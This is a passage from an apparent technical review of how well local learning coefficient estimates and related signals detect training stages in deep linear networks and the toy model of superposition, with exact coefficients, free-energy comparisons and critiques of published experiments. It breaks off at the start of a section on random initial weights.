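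In the table, the estimates fall steadily as the target loses modes and rise as the network gets wider, even though the exact λ never changes at these widths. The estimates contain information about the rank of the network's product matrix that doesn't come from λ.

### Counting dead directions

Because correlation was so easy to achieve, Shirodkar and Narayanan also devised a test with an exact numerical prediction. It concerns *dead directions* rather than the LLC. These are directions in weight space along which movement stops changing the network's outputs as training approaches a degenerate minimum.

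They trained linear networks with four, six or eight weight matrices on a diagonal target whose diagonal entries were 1, except for the last r, which were 0. Every weight matrix started diagonal, with the same small value in each of the r positions that training had to bring to zero. For each layer, they took the gradients of the loss on many individual examples and calculated the matrix of their average products.

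Each dead direction gives this matrix one eigenvalue that shrinks towards zero. If there are r dead directions and their eigenvalues all shrink as the same power t^p of some small quantity t, the logarithm of the smallest eigenvalue changes as p·ln t, whatever r is. The logarithm of the product of all the positive eigenvalues changes as r·p·ln t. The slope of this second logarithm against ln t, divided by its value in a run with one dead direction, should therefore equal r.

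Over seven configurations, the measured ratios averaged 1.96, 3.13 and 3.97 for r = 2, 3 and 4, while the slope of the smallest eigenvalue stayed the same. A vague measure of complexity would not produce these ratios, so this test is much more demanding than a rank correlation.

However, the spread grows with r. The standard deviations were 0.09, 0.51 and 0.65, so a single measurement would often fail to distinguish three dead directions from four. The starting weights also made all the dead directions shrink together, as the prediction requires, so random initial weights would be a harder test. In an eighth configuration, the dead directions began so close to the noise level that no slope could be fitted.

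Even with ideal data, the count comes from comparing a slope measured over part of a training run with a reference run. It can describe an approach to a degenerate minimum but can't give the rank at a single checkpoint.

### From a fixed minimum to a training run

A stage detector must detect a change in the LLC between checkpoints of one run, and the relative size of that change depends heavily on the network. In the network with three units per layer, learning the first mode raises λ by 14%, from 3.5 to 4. In a network with ten weight matrices and 1,000 units per layer, it raises λ by less than 0.2%, from 275,000 to 275,450.

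The ordering test by Hitchcock and Hoogland was easier than this. Their networks of about 10 million weights had widths between 500 and 2,000, so the true coefficients could differ more than tenfold. A sampler could order most pairs of these networks correctly and still miss every step in a single training run.

Random error and bias are problems at different network sizes. For an ideal sampler, the excess loss multiplied by nβ has a standard deviation of √λ. Detecting a step in λ from 3.5 to 4 at four standard errors would therefore take about 500 independent samples at each checkpoint, and many more SGLD steps, because successive steps are strongly correlated. For the wide network, the same calculation gives only about 40 independent samples, because √λ is tiny compared with λ.

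Bias is the greater danger there. A constant bias doesn't affect a detector, but one that shifts by a fraction of a percent between checkpoints could hide a real step or create a false one. Such a shift is possible because the bias depends on the kind of minimum, as Hitchcock and Hoogland showed, and training can change how degenerate the current weights are.

Even an ideal estimator would detect a new mode at a different time from the mode's half-rise time. If the estimator uses the network's current outputs as the target, it begins to detect a mode roughly when removing that mode would raise the loss by λ/(nβ). In the run with singular values 4, 2 and 1, the half-rise times of the first two modes are 1.32 and 2.48.

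- With a million examples and nβ = 72,000, the estimate would rise at about 0.6 and 1.2. It would register the second mode before the first was half learned.
- With nβ = 100, it would rise at about 1.0 and 2.0.

In both cases the detector would miss the third mode, which doesn't change λ. Collecting more data while keeping β at 1/ln n therefore makes the detector fire earlier, even though the training run is unchanged.

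Furman and Lau published LLC curves of this kind for linear networks learning one mode after another. The networks had five inputs and five outputs and were trained from small random weights toward a diagonal target with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The estimates rose as the loss fell, and Furman and Lau conclude that the estimator can quickly detect a move to a new saddle. They report no timing errors and point out that the loss curve already shows these transitions, so the estimator isn't needed to find them.

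It is less clear that the curves show λ changing. If the hidden layers have ten or more units, the formula gives λ = 12.5 for every rank from 0 to 5, at any depth. An exact LLC curve would then be flat.

The estimates may have risen anyway because the chains were short. Furman and Lau took 100 sampling steps at each checkpoint, compared with at least 10,000 in their accuracy tests. With a step size of 10⁻⁶, the noise moves each weight by only about 0.01 in 100 steps. For a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, the first estimate would be below 1 instead of 12.5.

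In such a short chain, how much the loss rises depends mainly on the curvature around the starting point, and this curvature grows as the network learns more modes. The estimator may have detected the stages correctly while measuring curvature more than λ. That would weaken the case for using it where curvature fails, and those situations are the main reason to prefer the LLC.

A narrower network could separate the two explanations. For a network with two weight matrices and five hidden units, the exact coefficients for ranks 0 to 5 are 9.5, 10.5, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 12.5. An experimenter could lengthen the chains until the estimates stopped rising, then check the height of each step as well as its timing. Because λ is the same at ranks 4 and 5, estimates that rose about as much at the last mode as at the others would be tracking something other than λ.

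## What is known exactly about the toy model of superposition?

The toy model of superposition is closer than a deep linear network to the networks people want to monitor, because its output is nonlinear. It still permits some exact results.

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the model in 2022. *Superposition* means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, by letting the directions that stand for them overlap. The model's output is

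ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W compresses the input x to fewer dimensions, and its transpose Wᵀ expands the result back to the original number. The model then adds a vector b, which holds one bias per feature, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. "Toy Models of Superposition", published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, calls this the "ReLU Output" model.

Column i of W is the vector for feature i. If only feature i is active, with value μ, output j is ReLU(μg + b_j), where g is the dot product of the vectors for features i and j. Two vectors at a right or obtuse angle have a dot product of zero or less, so ReLU removes the interference between them as long as the bias isn't positive. Vectors at an acute angle interfere unless a negative bias cancels the effect.

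### A formula for the loss

In the original model, several features can be active at once. Chen and colleagues studied the limit of high sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature. Each feature is equally likely to be active, and the active one has a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared distance between input and output.

In this limit each output is a straight line in μ, cut off at zero, so the average takes only elementary integrals. Suppose b_j is negative and g is larger than −b_j. Output j then switches on at μ = −b_j/g, and its average squared error while feature i is active is

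∫ (gμ + b_j)² dμ = (g + b_j)³/(3g),

with the integral running from −b_j/g to 1. Adding up terms like this gives the loss for any W and b. The formula changes form wherever an output is about to switch on or off.

An ignored feature has a zero vector and a negative bias, so its output is always zero. Its average squared error while active is 1/3. With six features, each active a sixth of the time, one ignored feature adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss. Setting the bias to 1/12 instead makes the network always output the feature's average value, 1/12, which lowers the loss by 1/144, or about 0.007.

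The formula does not apply when features can be active at the same time. Neubauer and Assis reproduced the results of Chen and colleagues, then explored that case experimentally over a wide range of sparsities.

### Polygons and their variants

With two hidden dimensions, the feature vectors lie in a plane, and Chen and colleagues proved that certain polygons with four to eight vertices are critical points. In a standard k-gon, k vectors have the same length, the same bias and equal angles between neighbours, and the network does not represent the remaining features.

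In the pentagon, the vectors have length 1.170 and the bias is −0.282. Neighbours are 72° apart, so their dot product is 0.423. A feature with value 1 produces 1.088 at its own output and 0.141 at each neighbour's. The negative bias removes most of the interference and the extra length makes up for the bias, but values below 0.206 produce no output. Hexagon neighbours are only 60° apart and need a stronger bias of −0.618, so values below 0.354 produce no output.

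Every extra vertex therefore makes the other features less accurate. The second column below gives the total error of the represented features as a multiple of the error from ignoring one feature.

| Polygon | Error of represented features | Loss with six features | Loss with eight features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 0.1111 | 0.1667 |
| Pentagon | 0.237 | 0.0687 | 0.1349 |
| Hexagon | 0.867 | 0.0482 | 0.1195 |
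| Heptagon | 1.749 | – | 0.1145 |
| Octagon | 2.773 | – | 0.1155 |

Going from a pentagon to a hexagon adds 0.63 to the error but removes 1 by representing another feature. Going from a heptagon to an octagon also removes 1 but adds 1.02, so with eight features the octagon has a higher loss than the heptagon, even though it represents all eight.

The six-feature model has 18 known families of critical points. They come from two kinds of variation:

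- An ignored feature can have the positive bias of 1/12 instead of a negative one. A plus sign marks this, so a pentagon with one such bias is the 5⁺-gon.
- A vertex of a square can be dead, with a bias so negative that its output never switches on. A minus sign marks this.

There is one hexagon, and there are two pentagons. The squares can have zero, one or two positive biases and between zero and four dead vertices, which makes 15. A square with d dead vertices and q positive biases has a loss of

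(2 + d)/18 − q/144.

Each of the 18 families has a different loss, so the height of a plateau is enough to tell them apart. But some of these losses differ by only 0.007, and noise in the loss curve could easily hide a difference that small. Chen and colleagues also call the list a partial classification and do not claim to have found every critical point, so a plateau at some other height wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong.

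For polygons that use all the features, finding a critical point means solving two polynomial equations in the shared length and the shared bias. Chen and colleagues solved these by computer for five to eight features. For more than eight, they conjecture that the polygon is a critical point if the number of features is a multiple of four, and that otherwise no such polygon exists. They found a solution for every multiple of four they tried, and none for any other number from nine to 203.

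### Three exact coefficients

With two hidden dimensions and six features, the model has 18 parameters, 12 weights in W and 6 biases. At three of the known points, the loss is smooth and rises quadratically in every direction that isn't flat, so λ is half the number of directions that aren't flat.

| Critical point | Flat directions | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
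| Hexagon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

At the hexagon, the only change that leaves the loss alone is rotating all the vectors together. That leaves 17 directions that do change the loss, so λ = 17/2. The pentagon has three more directions that leave the loss alone. The sixth feature's vector can be any sufficiently short vector (two directions) and its bias any sufficiently negative number (one direction) without switching an output on. That leaves 14 directions that change the loss, so λ = 7. At the 5⁺-gon the sixth output is always on, so its vector has to be exactly zero and its bias exactly 1/12. Moving from the pentagon to either of the other two points therefore fixes three parameters and raises λ by 3/2.

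Squares are harder because their biases are exactly 0 and their neighbouring vectors are exactly perpendicular, which puts several outputs right at the point of switching on. In a model with four features, raising one bias by a small amount δ adds about ¾δ² to the loss, while lowering it by the same amount adds only about ¼δ², because a raised bias makes the output respond to the two perpendicular features as well as its own. The loss therefore has no single second derivative there, and the number of flat directions depends on the side of approach. For the four-feature square, Chen and colleagues list 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, one for each kind of region around the point. They give no theoretical values for squares in larger models.

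The volume definition of λ doesn't need second derivatives, so it works for the plain square. With six features, the loss given by the closed formula rises roughly as the squared distance from the square in every direction except three: the rotation and the biases of the two ignored features. The low-loss volume then shrinks as ε^(15/2), so λ is 7.5. The same count gives a λ of 8 for the 4⁺-gon.

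Both values are higher than the pentagon's 7, which is surprising because the square is a simpler shape. The pentagon's negative biases allow a short sixth vector without raising the loss. At the square, any vector for an ignored feature points partly towards a vertex and interferes with it. If this count is right, a network that goes from a square to a pentagon lowers both its loss and its λ. Chen and colleagues do not give these two values, and the sampled estimates they use for the squares are well below them.

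### When more data favours the hexagon

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It starts with a probability distribution over all of them, the *prior*, and raises the probability of weights that explain the data well. The result is the *posterior*. After n examples, weights with average loss L keep a factor of about e^(−nL), and the volume of nearly equally good weights around them shrinks as n^(−λ). The posterior mass near a critical point is roughly the product of the two. Its negative logarithm is the *free energy*,

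F ≈ nL + λ ln n + constant,

and the region with the lowest free energy holds the most mass. With little data the λ term matters most and favours the pentagon. With more data the loss term takes over and favours the hexagon.

The hexagon's free energy minus the pentagon's is

−0.02055n + 1.5 ln n + constant.

Without the constant, the difference is +4.9 at 100 examples and −10.2 at 1,000, crossing zero at about 445. Chen and colleagues also include a constant from the prior, which is a standard normal distribution for every parameter and so penalises large weights. This constant adds 6.38 for the hexagon and 3.62 for the pentagon, and the 2.75 gap between these values moves the predicted switch to 601 examples. The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss, so with enough data the hexagon is always favoured over it.

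To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior with a Markov chain method. They generated ten datasets for each sample size n and ran six chains on each. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the vectors and the number of positive biases, and inspected clusters of samples to check that they lay near the known critical points. The pentagon held the largest share of the posterior at smaller sample sizes, and the hexagon overtook it between 600 and 700 examples. With five features, the largest share likewise moved from the square to the pentagon.

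The match with 601 is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation leaves out a factor of ½ that makes a large difference. The stated likelihood is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f‖²), where f is the network's output, so the first term of the free energy should be nL/2.

| Loss term | Constant included | Predicted switch |
|---|---|---|
| nL | none | 445 |
| nL | prior | 601 |
| nL/2 | none | 1,010 |
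| nL/2 | prior | 1,317 |

With the factor included, the prediction is about twice the observed value. Sampling found the switch directly, so this discrepancy doesn't count against the switch itself. The free energy has other constants that the calculation ignores, and a switch at 650 would need them to favour the hexagon by about 5.8. That is plausible, because the hexagon fixes three more directions than the pentagon, and the standard expansion for a smooth minimum contributes (3/2) ln 2π, or about 2.8, for those alone. The theory therefore gets the direction and rough size of the switch right, but the agreement to within a hundred examples is probably luck.

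Below about 400 examples, the posterior is so spread out that many samples are not clearly near any critical point. At 4,000 examples, most chains got stuck near the critical point where they started, so the proportions of samples near each critical point were no longer very informative.

### Why there are no exact times

The sample size n in this calculation is the number of examples in the dataset, not the number of training steps. An SGD run uses a fixed dataset, and no formula converts a switch at 601 examples into a step number.

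The pentagon is a local minimum, so gradient flow that reaches it stays there. In linear networks, by contrast, the waiting time comes from small weights growing along a downhill direction at a saddle. Gradient noise doesn't help SGD much at the pentagon, because inside the flat region the sixth output is off for every input and the sixth feature switches on none of the other outputs. No training example therefore produces any gradient for the sixth vector or its bias. SGD can leave only if changes in the other five vectors switch an output on, which is most likely near the edge of the flat region.

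This probably explains why Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the posterior makes that switch. They suggest the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. They did see SGD move from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon, so runs can sometimes leave the pentagon.

A switch in the posterior, then, need not show up in training. The *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which Chen and colleagues propose, goes the other way. Whenever training moves from one critical point to another, there should be some sample size at which the posterior comes to prefer the second over the first. If the constants are left out, the two free energies cross where

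n/ln n = −Δλ/ΔL,

where Δλ and ΔL are the changes in λ and in the loss. Training lowers the loss, so a crossing at a realistic sample size requires λ to rise.

Chen and colleagues list eight moves that SGD made between the known critical points. They compared free energies for each and concluded that six have a Bayesian antecedent. The other two would happen at sample sizes too small for the comparison to be conclusive.

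Chen and colleagues give an exact λ for both ends of only one of the eight transitions, the one from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon. The free energies of these two regions cross at about 1,600 examples, calculated on the same basis as the figure of 601. The hexagon already holds most of the posterior by then, so the crossing only changes which of two minor regions holds more of the rest. The crossing still counts under the hypothesis, which doesn't require either region to dominate.

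The remaining seven comparisons use sampled estimates of λ for the squares. For the move from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon, Chen and colleagues take λ to rise by 2 and calculate a crossing near 380 examples. If the 4⁺-gon's λ is 8, then λ falls by 1, and the formula gives no crossing at any sample size where the formula is reliable. The hypothesis may still hold for this move, since the formula is only an approximation at a few hundred examples. But the evidence for the hypothesis depends heavily on estimates at the points where the theory is weakest, and all of the evidence comes from a model with 18 parameters.

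### Phases in much larger models

Polygons are specific to two hidden dimensions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of model with up to 65,536 features and hidden widths from 10 to 16,384, and allowed many features to be active at once. In a narrow model, the feature vectors split into two groups, one with lengths of order 1 and the other with lengths close to zero, even though all the features were equally common and equally important. As the width increased, the model represented more features, until at a critical width it represented all of them.

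The explanation is a trade-off much like the one between pentagon and hexagon. Ignoring a feature has a fixed cost. Representing it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the model gets wider. Guo and colleagues treated the interference as Gaussian noise and found that, for n features of which E are active on average, the critical width grows roughly as

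E ln(n/E).

For 10,000 features with 50 active, the formula gives a critical width of about 265. In that setting, Guo and colleagues count trained models as representing every feature at widths of 350 and above. The formula is meant for the limit where E is large and n is much larger still, and it gives the trend better than the exact value. As the model gets wider, the loss falls slowly until the critical width, then roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

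These phases describe models at the end of training, one for each width, so they provide no boundaries within a run for a stage detector to find. The boundary between the two phases is also approximate. Guo and colleagues used a single random seed for most settings, and write that they "do not locate the critical point precisely" and take only its trend from the experiments. They measure progress towards full representation with the ratio (Σs²)²/Σs⁴, where s is the length of each feature's vector. The ratio equals k if k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero. It would be 5 for a pentagon whose sixth vector is zero and 6 for a hexagon, so someone could also track it over the checkpoints of a small model, where the answers are known.

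## How have detectors performed on the toy model of superposition?

The toy model's known critical points give a list of states. Although the model has no exact transition times to score a detector against, an experimenter can work out which state a run is in at each checkpoint, then see whether the detector fires when the run moves to another one.

### Do training runs pause at the known losses?

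Chen and colleagues checked this with two sets of SGD runs on the model with six features and two hidden dimensions. They started one set at squares, with a little random noise added to every parameter, and trained for 4,500 passes through 1,000 examples. They chose this start because runs from it pass through several high-loss critical points early in training. For the other set, they drew 400 starting points from the Bayesian posterior for 100 examples and trained for 5,000 passes.

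In both sets, the plateaus occurred at losses on the list. Chen and colleagues also drew the feature vectors at the plateaus of individual runs, and the arrangements matched the known critical points. The eight moves they observed form four sequences. The table describes each state by the number of features it represents and the number of ignored features with a positive bias. The losses follow from the formulas in the previous section.

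| Features represented | Positive biases | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 0.271 → 0.222 |
| 2 → 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 |
| 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 | 2 → 1 → 0 → 1 | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 |

In every move except the last, the network represents one more feature and loses one positive bias. This makes sense because an ignored feature with a positive bias has an output that is always on, so training examples keep pushing on its weights, while one with a negative bias gets no such push. This is probably why the runs that stayed among the squares ended at squares with no positive biases.

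Each of the six moves between squares lowers the loss by the same amount, 7/144 (about 0.049), so the loss before and after a move can identify it but the size of the drop can't. Chen and colleagues also used their closed formula to compute the exact average loss over all possible inputs at points along each run, which removes the noise of a finite test set. This helps when two loss levels are only 0.007 apart.

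The list of critical points describes where these runs pause. Ordinary training begins from small random weights, but neither set of runs did, and of the 30 runs that started at squares, only about a quarter made any move.

### LLC estimates along the runs

Every 30 passes, Chen and colleagues estimated the LLC with 500 steps of SGLD. They used all 1,000 examples at each step, with a step size of 0.001 and a pull of strength 1, and smoothed the curve over six estimates. In the runs they show, the estimate jumped at each transition as the loss fell, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

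The estimates were negative at the most degenerate squares, which is impossible for a true LLC. These settings let the chain of sampled weights drift by about 0.6 in 500 steps in a direction where the loss is flat, and the vectors of a square are only 1 unit long. A chain that starts at a high-loss square can therefore move to a lower-loss arrangement. If it spent all its time one level lower, its average loss would be 0.049 below the starting value. Multiplying this change in loss by n/ln n, about 145 here, gives an estimate near −7.

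A smaller step size prevents this, but the right size depends on the critical point, and nobody knows in advance which critical points a run will visit. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the settings fixed and used only the ranking of the estimates, where a higher value means a less degenerate point.

They also estimated the LLC at all 18 known critical points, this time with tuned settings. They used 5,000 examples, a pull of 0.1 and ten chains of 10,000 steps at each point. The step size was 0.00005 for the pentagons and the hexagon but only 0.0000005 for the most degenerate squares. They discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. Three of the results can be compared with exact values.

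| Critical point | Exact λ | Tuned estimate | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.6 |

The estimates are 6% to 17% too high, which is roughly one standard deviation in each case.

The order of the 18 estimates is less informative than it looks, because it almost exactly matches the reversed order of the losses, with a rank correlation of 0.996. Reporting the negative of the loss would have ranked the points nearly as well. Tuning may also have contributed to the order, since the lower-loss groups got larger step sizes, and steps that are too small lower the estimate. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates mostly rise as the loss falls even within groups that share a step size.

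The estimate and the exact λ both rise from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon. From the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon, the tuned estimate rises from 5.8 to 7.7, but λ falls according to the direction count in the previous section. If the count is right, the LLC curve jumped at a real transition but in the wrong direction, because the estimate at the 4⁺-gon was too low.

### A run in which the estimate fell

Shirodkar and Narayanan tested several signals on a model of the same size. They trained it for 20,000 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight separately. Each feature was inactive 99.9% of the time and counted 0.85 times as much in the loss as the one before it. The main transition came at about step 250.

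| Signal | Step 0 | Step 250 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0013 | 0.00082 | down 37% |
| Smallest singular value of the hidden activations | 0.30 | 2.39 | up 8-fold |
| Smallest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance at the hidden layer | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ | down 540-fold |
| LLC estimate | 0.243 | 0.075 | down 3.3-fold |

The singular value is close to zero when the hidden activations lie almost on a line, so its rise means the network had begun to use both hidden dimensions. The eigenvalue is the dead-direction signal from Shirodkar and Narayanan's linear-network tests. They conclude that all of these signals detect the transition.

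The table only weakly supports that conclusion. It compares the random initial weights with one later checkpoint, and nearly any measurement will change during a network's first 250 steps. A useful detector's signal must also change more around step 250 than at other times. The paper plots the signals over the whole run, but it gives no timing errors or false-alarm rates and covers only one run.

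Shirodkar and Narayanan also trained models of this size at six sparsities, with five seeds each. They measured how closely the gradient eigenvalue and the smallest singular value of the weight matrix rose and fell together. The average rank correlation was 0.84 when features were inactive 90% of the time, 0.36 at 50%, and −0.68 at 5%, where the two signals tended to move in opposite directions. These correlations measure whether the two signals agree, and they could agree while both missed a boundary.

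### Why does the LLC estimate rise in one test and fall in the other?

The experiments differ in at least four ways, and no published test changes them one at a time.

The optimizer probably matters least. Adam can change which weights a run visits and how quickly, but it does not affect the LLC of a given set of weights.

The feature weighting matters more because it changes the loss surface itself. When the features are weighted unequally, the regular polygons may not be critical points, and the exact coefficients of Chen and colleagues no longer apply.

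The starting points also differ. Chen and colleagues compared one plateau with the next, while Shirodkar and Narayanan compared random initial weights with weights partway through training. Random weights are not at a minimum of the loss, so the LLC isn't defined there. The loss can fall as well as rise along a chain started from them, and the resulting estimate depends on the slope as much as on the volume of low-loss weights.

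The loss suggests that the later checkpoint isn't at a simple plateau either. The following calculations assume that active features take values uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the original model, and that the loss is summed over features. A network that outputs only zeros would have a loss of 0.00138, close to the value at step 0. The loss would be 0.00105 if the network perfectly represented only the most important feature, and 0.00077 if it perfectly represented only the top two. The loss at step 250 lies between these last two values.

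Finally, the scale of the estimates suggests a problem with the sampler. Chen and colleagues' three exact coefficients for a model of this size are between 7 and 8.5, while these estimates are below 0.25. The loss is tiny because features are so rarely active. The software multiplies the average excess loss over a batch of B examples by B/ln B, which is about 145 if B is 1,000. Erasing everything the network had learned by step 250 would raise the loss by about 0.0006 and the estimate by less than 0.1, so the estimator can hardly distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

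The starting point and the sampler are therefore the most likely causes, and a simple test could separate them from the rest. Someone could estimate the LLC at each saved checkpoint of a single run, once with each group's settings. If the two curves moved in opposite directions, the sampler alone would be enough to explain the disagreement.

An LLC estimate can fall during training without being wrong. The forum post *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that the LLC decreased as a small transformer learned more structured solutions, in which different attention heads had different functions. The estimate also fell during one of the five stages in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. A detector should therefore look for changes in either direction, but the direction alone doesn't show whether the model has gained or lost a skill.

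### What happens when there is no transition?

An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tested stage detection on the toy model. It used 20 networks with two hidden dimensions, trained with the same settings but different random seeds, with features inactive 70% of the time. The event to detect was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00.

Only about a quarter of the runs showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. This comparison is better than comparing the estimate before and after the jump, because it accounts for changes in the estimate throughout training. But the result is based on about five runs.

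Later runs used a lower sparsity, with features inactive only 30% of the time. The network kept two features, one for each hidden dimension, and there was no jump to detect. The LLC estimate still drifted about three times as much as it had at the original sparsity. An alarm set low enough to catch the real jumps could easily go off in these runs.

Much of this threefold drift could come from a change in the scale of the loss. Features are active 70% of the time in the second setting and 30% in the first, so errors on them count for about 2.3 times as much in the average loss. A true LLC doesn't depend on the scale of the loss, but an estimate from a short or tightly confined sampling chain does. Even then, the drift would be a problem for anyone using the estimate as a detector, though it wouldn't count against the LLC itself.

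Features appeared at around step 700, well before the jump in effective rank, and the LLC effect coincided with the jump. The author concludes that the LLC doesn't track the emergence of features. However, effective rank is a poor reference for this model. The two singular values of the weight matrix are equal for any regular polygon, so the effective rank is exactly 2 for a square, a pentagon or a hexagon. A jump from 1.81 to 2 means that a lopsided arrangement became balanced. A move from a square to a pentagon, which adds a feature, would leave the effective rank unchanged.

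This is a single informal study, and its effect sizes may not replicate, but other work also supports the concern about drift. In Elliott and colleagues' grid-world agents, the LLC estimate jumped at the transitions between policies, but in every run it also fell gradually within the third phase, while the policy hardly changed. They interpret this fall as a change in how the weights represent the same policy. They may well be right, but without a known answer nobody can distinguish such a change from drift in the estimator.

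### Using the known states to score a detector

The usual alternative is to define the true boundaries by applying a rule to the loss curve, but the choice of rule can then determine the result. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 toy models for 4,500 steps each to test whether the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada smoothed the loss over about ten steps and counted a transition wherever a segment accounted for at least 10% of the total fall in loss.

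The logarithm of the transition time rose with the change in free energy under this rule, but fell with it under a simpler rule that didn't smooth the loss. Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive.

The three drops in Chen and colleagues' longest sequence make up 53%, 39% and 8% of the total fall in loss, so a 10% rule would find the first two and miss the third, the move from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon. This is the only observed move for which λ is known to rise. If an LLC-based detector correctly reported it, the report would be scored as a false alarm under this rule.

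Labelling each checkpoint by its state avoids the problem. The experimenter computes the exact loss from the closed formula, finds the nearest level on the list, and checks that the vectors and biases match. A true boundary is a change of label, and the only uncertainty in its timing comes from how long the move takes and how far apart the checkpoints are. Signals that are faster to compute have an advantage because they allow closer spacing. Shirodkar and Narayanan report computing times per checkpoint of about 1 millisecond for the singular value, 14 for the eigenvalue and 595 for the LLC.

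The move from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon would be the hardest case. The loss falls by only 0.007 while λ rises by 1.5, so an LLC-based detector could outperform the loss curve. It would need several chains at each checkpoint, because even with tuned settings, the difference between two single-chain estimates at these points has a standard deviation of about 1.5, as large as the rise in λ. Averaging ten chains would reduce that to about 0.5.

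The same model can supply the control runs. The hexagon has the lowest loss of the 18 known states, so a run started there should keep a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. If the loss and the vectors confirm that the run stayed at the hexagon, every alarm is false. Chen and colleagues also had more than 20 runs that started from squares and never made a transition, but their published examples include only runs that did. The LLC curves from the runs that didn't would show how often the estimate jumps without a transition.

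## Which assumptions behind the linear solution fail in practice, and how do the predicted times change?

The formula for learning times assumes white inputs, infinitely small steps without noise, and layers that start small, balanced and aligned with the target. Ordinary training violates all of these assumptions to some degree, and it often adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Some violations only shift the stage boundaries, so a small correction to the formula gives the new times, but others remove the boundaries. Numbers below without a source are calculated for the earlier example, a two-layer network with singular values 4, 2 and 1 whose modes all start at strength 0.0001.

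### How small do the initial weights have to be?

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot and colleagues drew every weight from a Gaussian distribution with variance N^(−γ), where N is the width of the hidden layers. They found that what lies near the starting point as N grows depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

Above the threshold, the run starts close to a saddle and far from any global minimum. With γ = 2, for example, the distance to the nearest saddle shrinks as 1/√N. Below the threshold, the run starts very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. Its outputs are still wrong despite this closeness, because tiny changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output of a wide network with fairly large weights.

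Researchers call the second situation the *lazy* regime, because the weights and the network's internal representations hardly change during training. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics occurs in the *rich* regime, where the representations adapt to the task.

Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks with widths of 10, 100 and 1,000 from ten random seeds each. In the lazy regime, the loss of the two wider networks fell exponentially, without plateaus. At the threshold, these two networks approached a saddle early in training, and their plateaus were about equally long at both widths. Above the threshold, plateaus lengthened as width grew. A variance of 1/N is a common choice for hidden layers, so many ordinary networks start near the threshold, where small differences in scale matter.

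The relative size of the layers matters too. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer networks in which one layer starts larger than the other. For an aligned mode with weights a and b, let κ be the conserved difference b² − a². Then a² + b² equals √(κ² + 4w²), and the growth equation becomes

dw/dt = √(κ² + 4w²) · (s − w).

With κ = 0 this is the earlier equation, and growth is S-shaped. When |κ| is much larger than s, the square root stays close to |κ|, and the solution is roughly

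w(t) = s(1 − e^(−|κ|t)).

Every mode then grows at the same relative rate, as in a single-layer network. The next table gives half-rise times for runs in which the first layer starts at zero and the second at √κ times the identity.

| κ | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

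The first row matches the balanced run. At κ = 0.1 the initial plateau is already gone, and the loss starts falling at about a tenth of its maximum rate. At κ = 1 the loss starts falling at nearly its maximum rate, and at κ = 10 the network learns all three modes together. The product of the two layers starts at exactly zero in all four runs, so a small initial output doesn't guarantee that the network will learn in stages. An experimenter has to check the size of each layer.

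A network whose input and output have different dimensions can go through a transition that the formula doesn't include. Dominé and colleagues found that a strong imbalance in one direction makes learning in such a network lazy, while a strong imbalance in the other makes it start lazy and become rich later, once the network can no longer reduce the error without changing its representations. The size of the imbalance determines the delay. A detector that reported this change would be right, even though no mode had just reached half strength.

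### When rounding error sets the time

Dominé and colleagues also describe a saddle that the exact solution never leaves. It arises in *reversal learning*, where a trained network has to learn the opposite of what it learned before.

Suppose the network with two weights has learned to multiply by 3, with a = b = √3, and the target changes to −3. Gradient flow keeps the weights equal, so their product is a² and can't become negative. The product falls to zero and the network stays at the saddle forever. In simulations, rounding errors make the weights slightly unequal, so the network escapes, but only after a long delay.

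The delay depends on the computer's precision. If rounding leaves the two weights 10⁻¹⁶ apart, the network gets halfway to −3 after about 12.6 time units. With a difference of 10⁻⁷, which is typical of lower-precision arithmetic, it takes about 5.7. The escape is a real stage boundary in the simulated run, but the mathematical model doesn't predict when it happens, so a test of detectors shouldn't use its time as an exact answer. Dominé and colleagues proved that when κ isn't zero, reversal succeeds even without rounding error.

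### Random initial weights

For two layers with random weights, the formula still works approximately if we replace w₀ with a number calculated from those weights.

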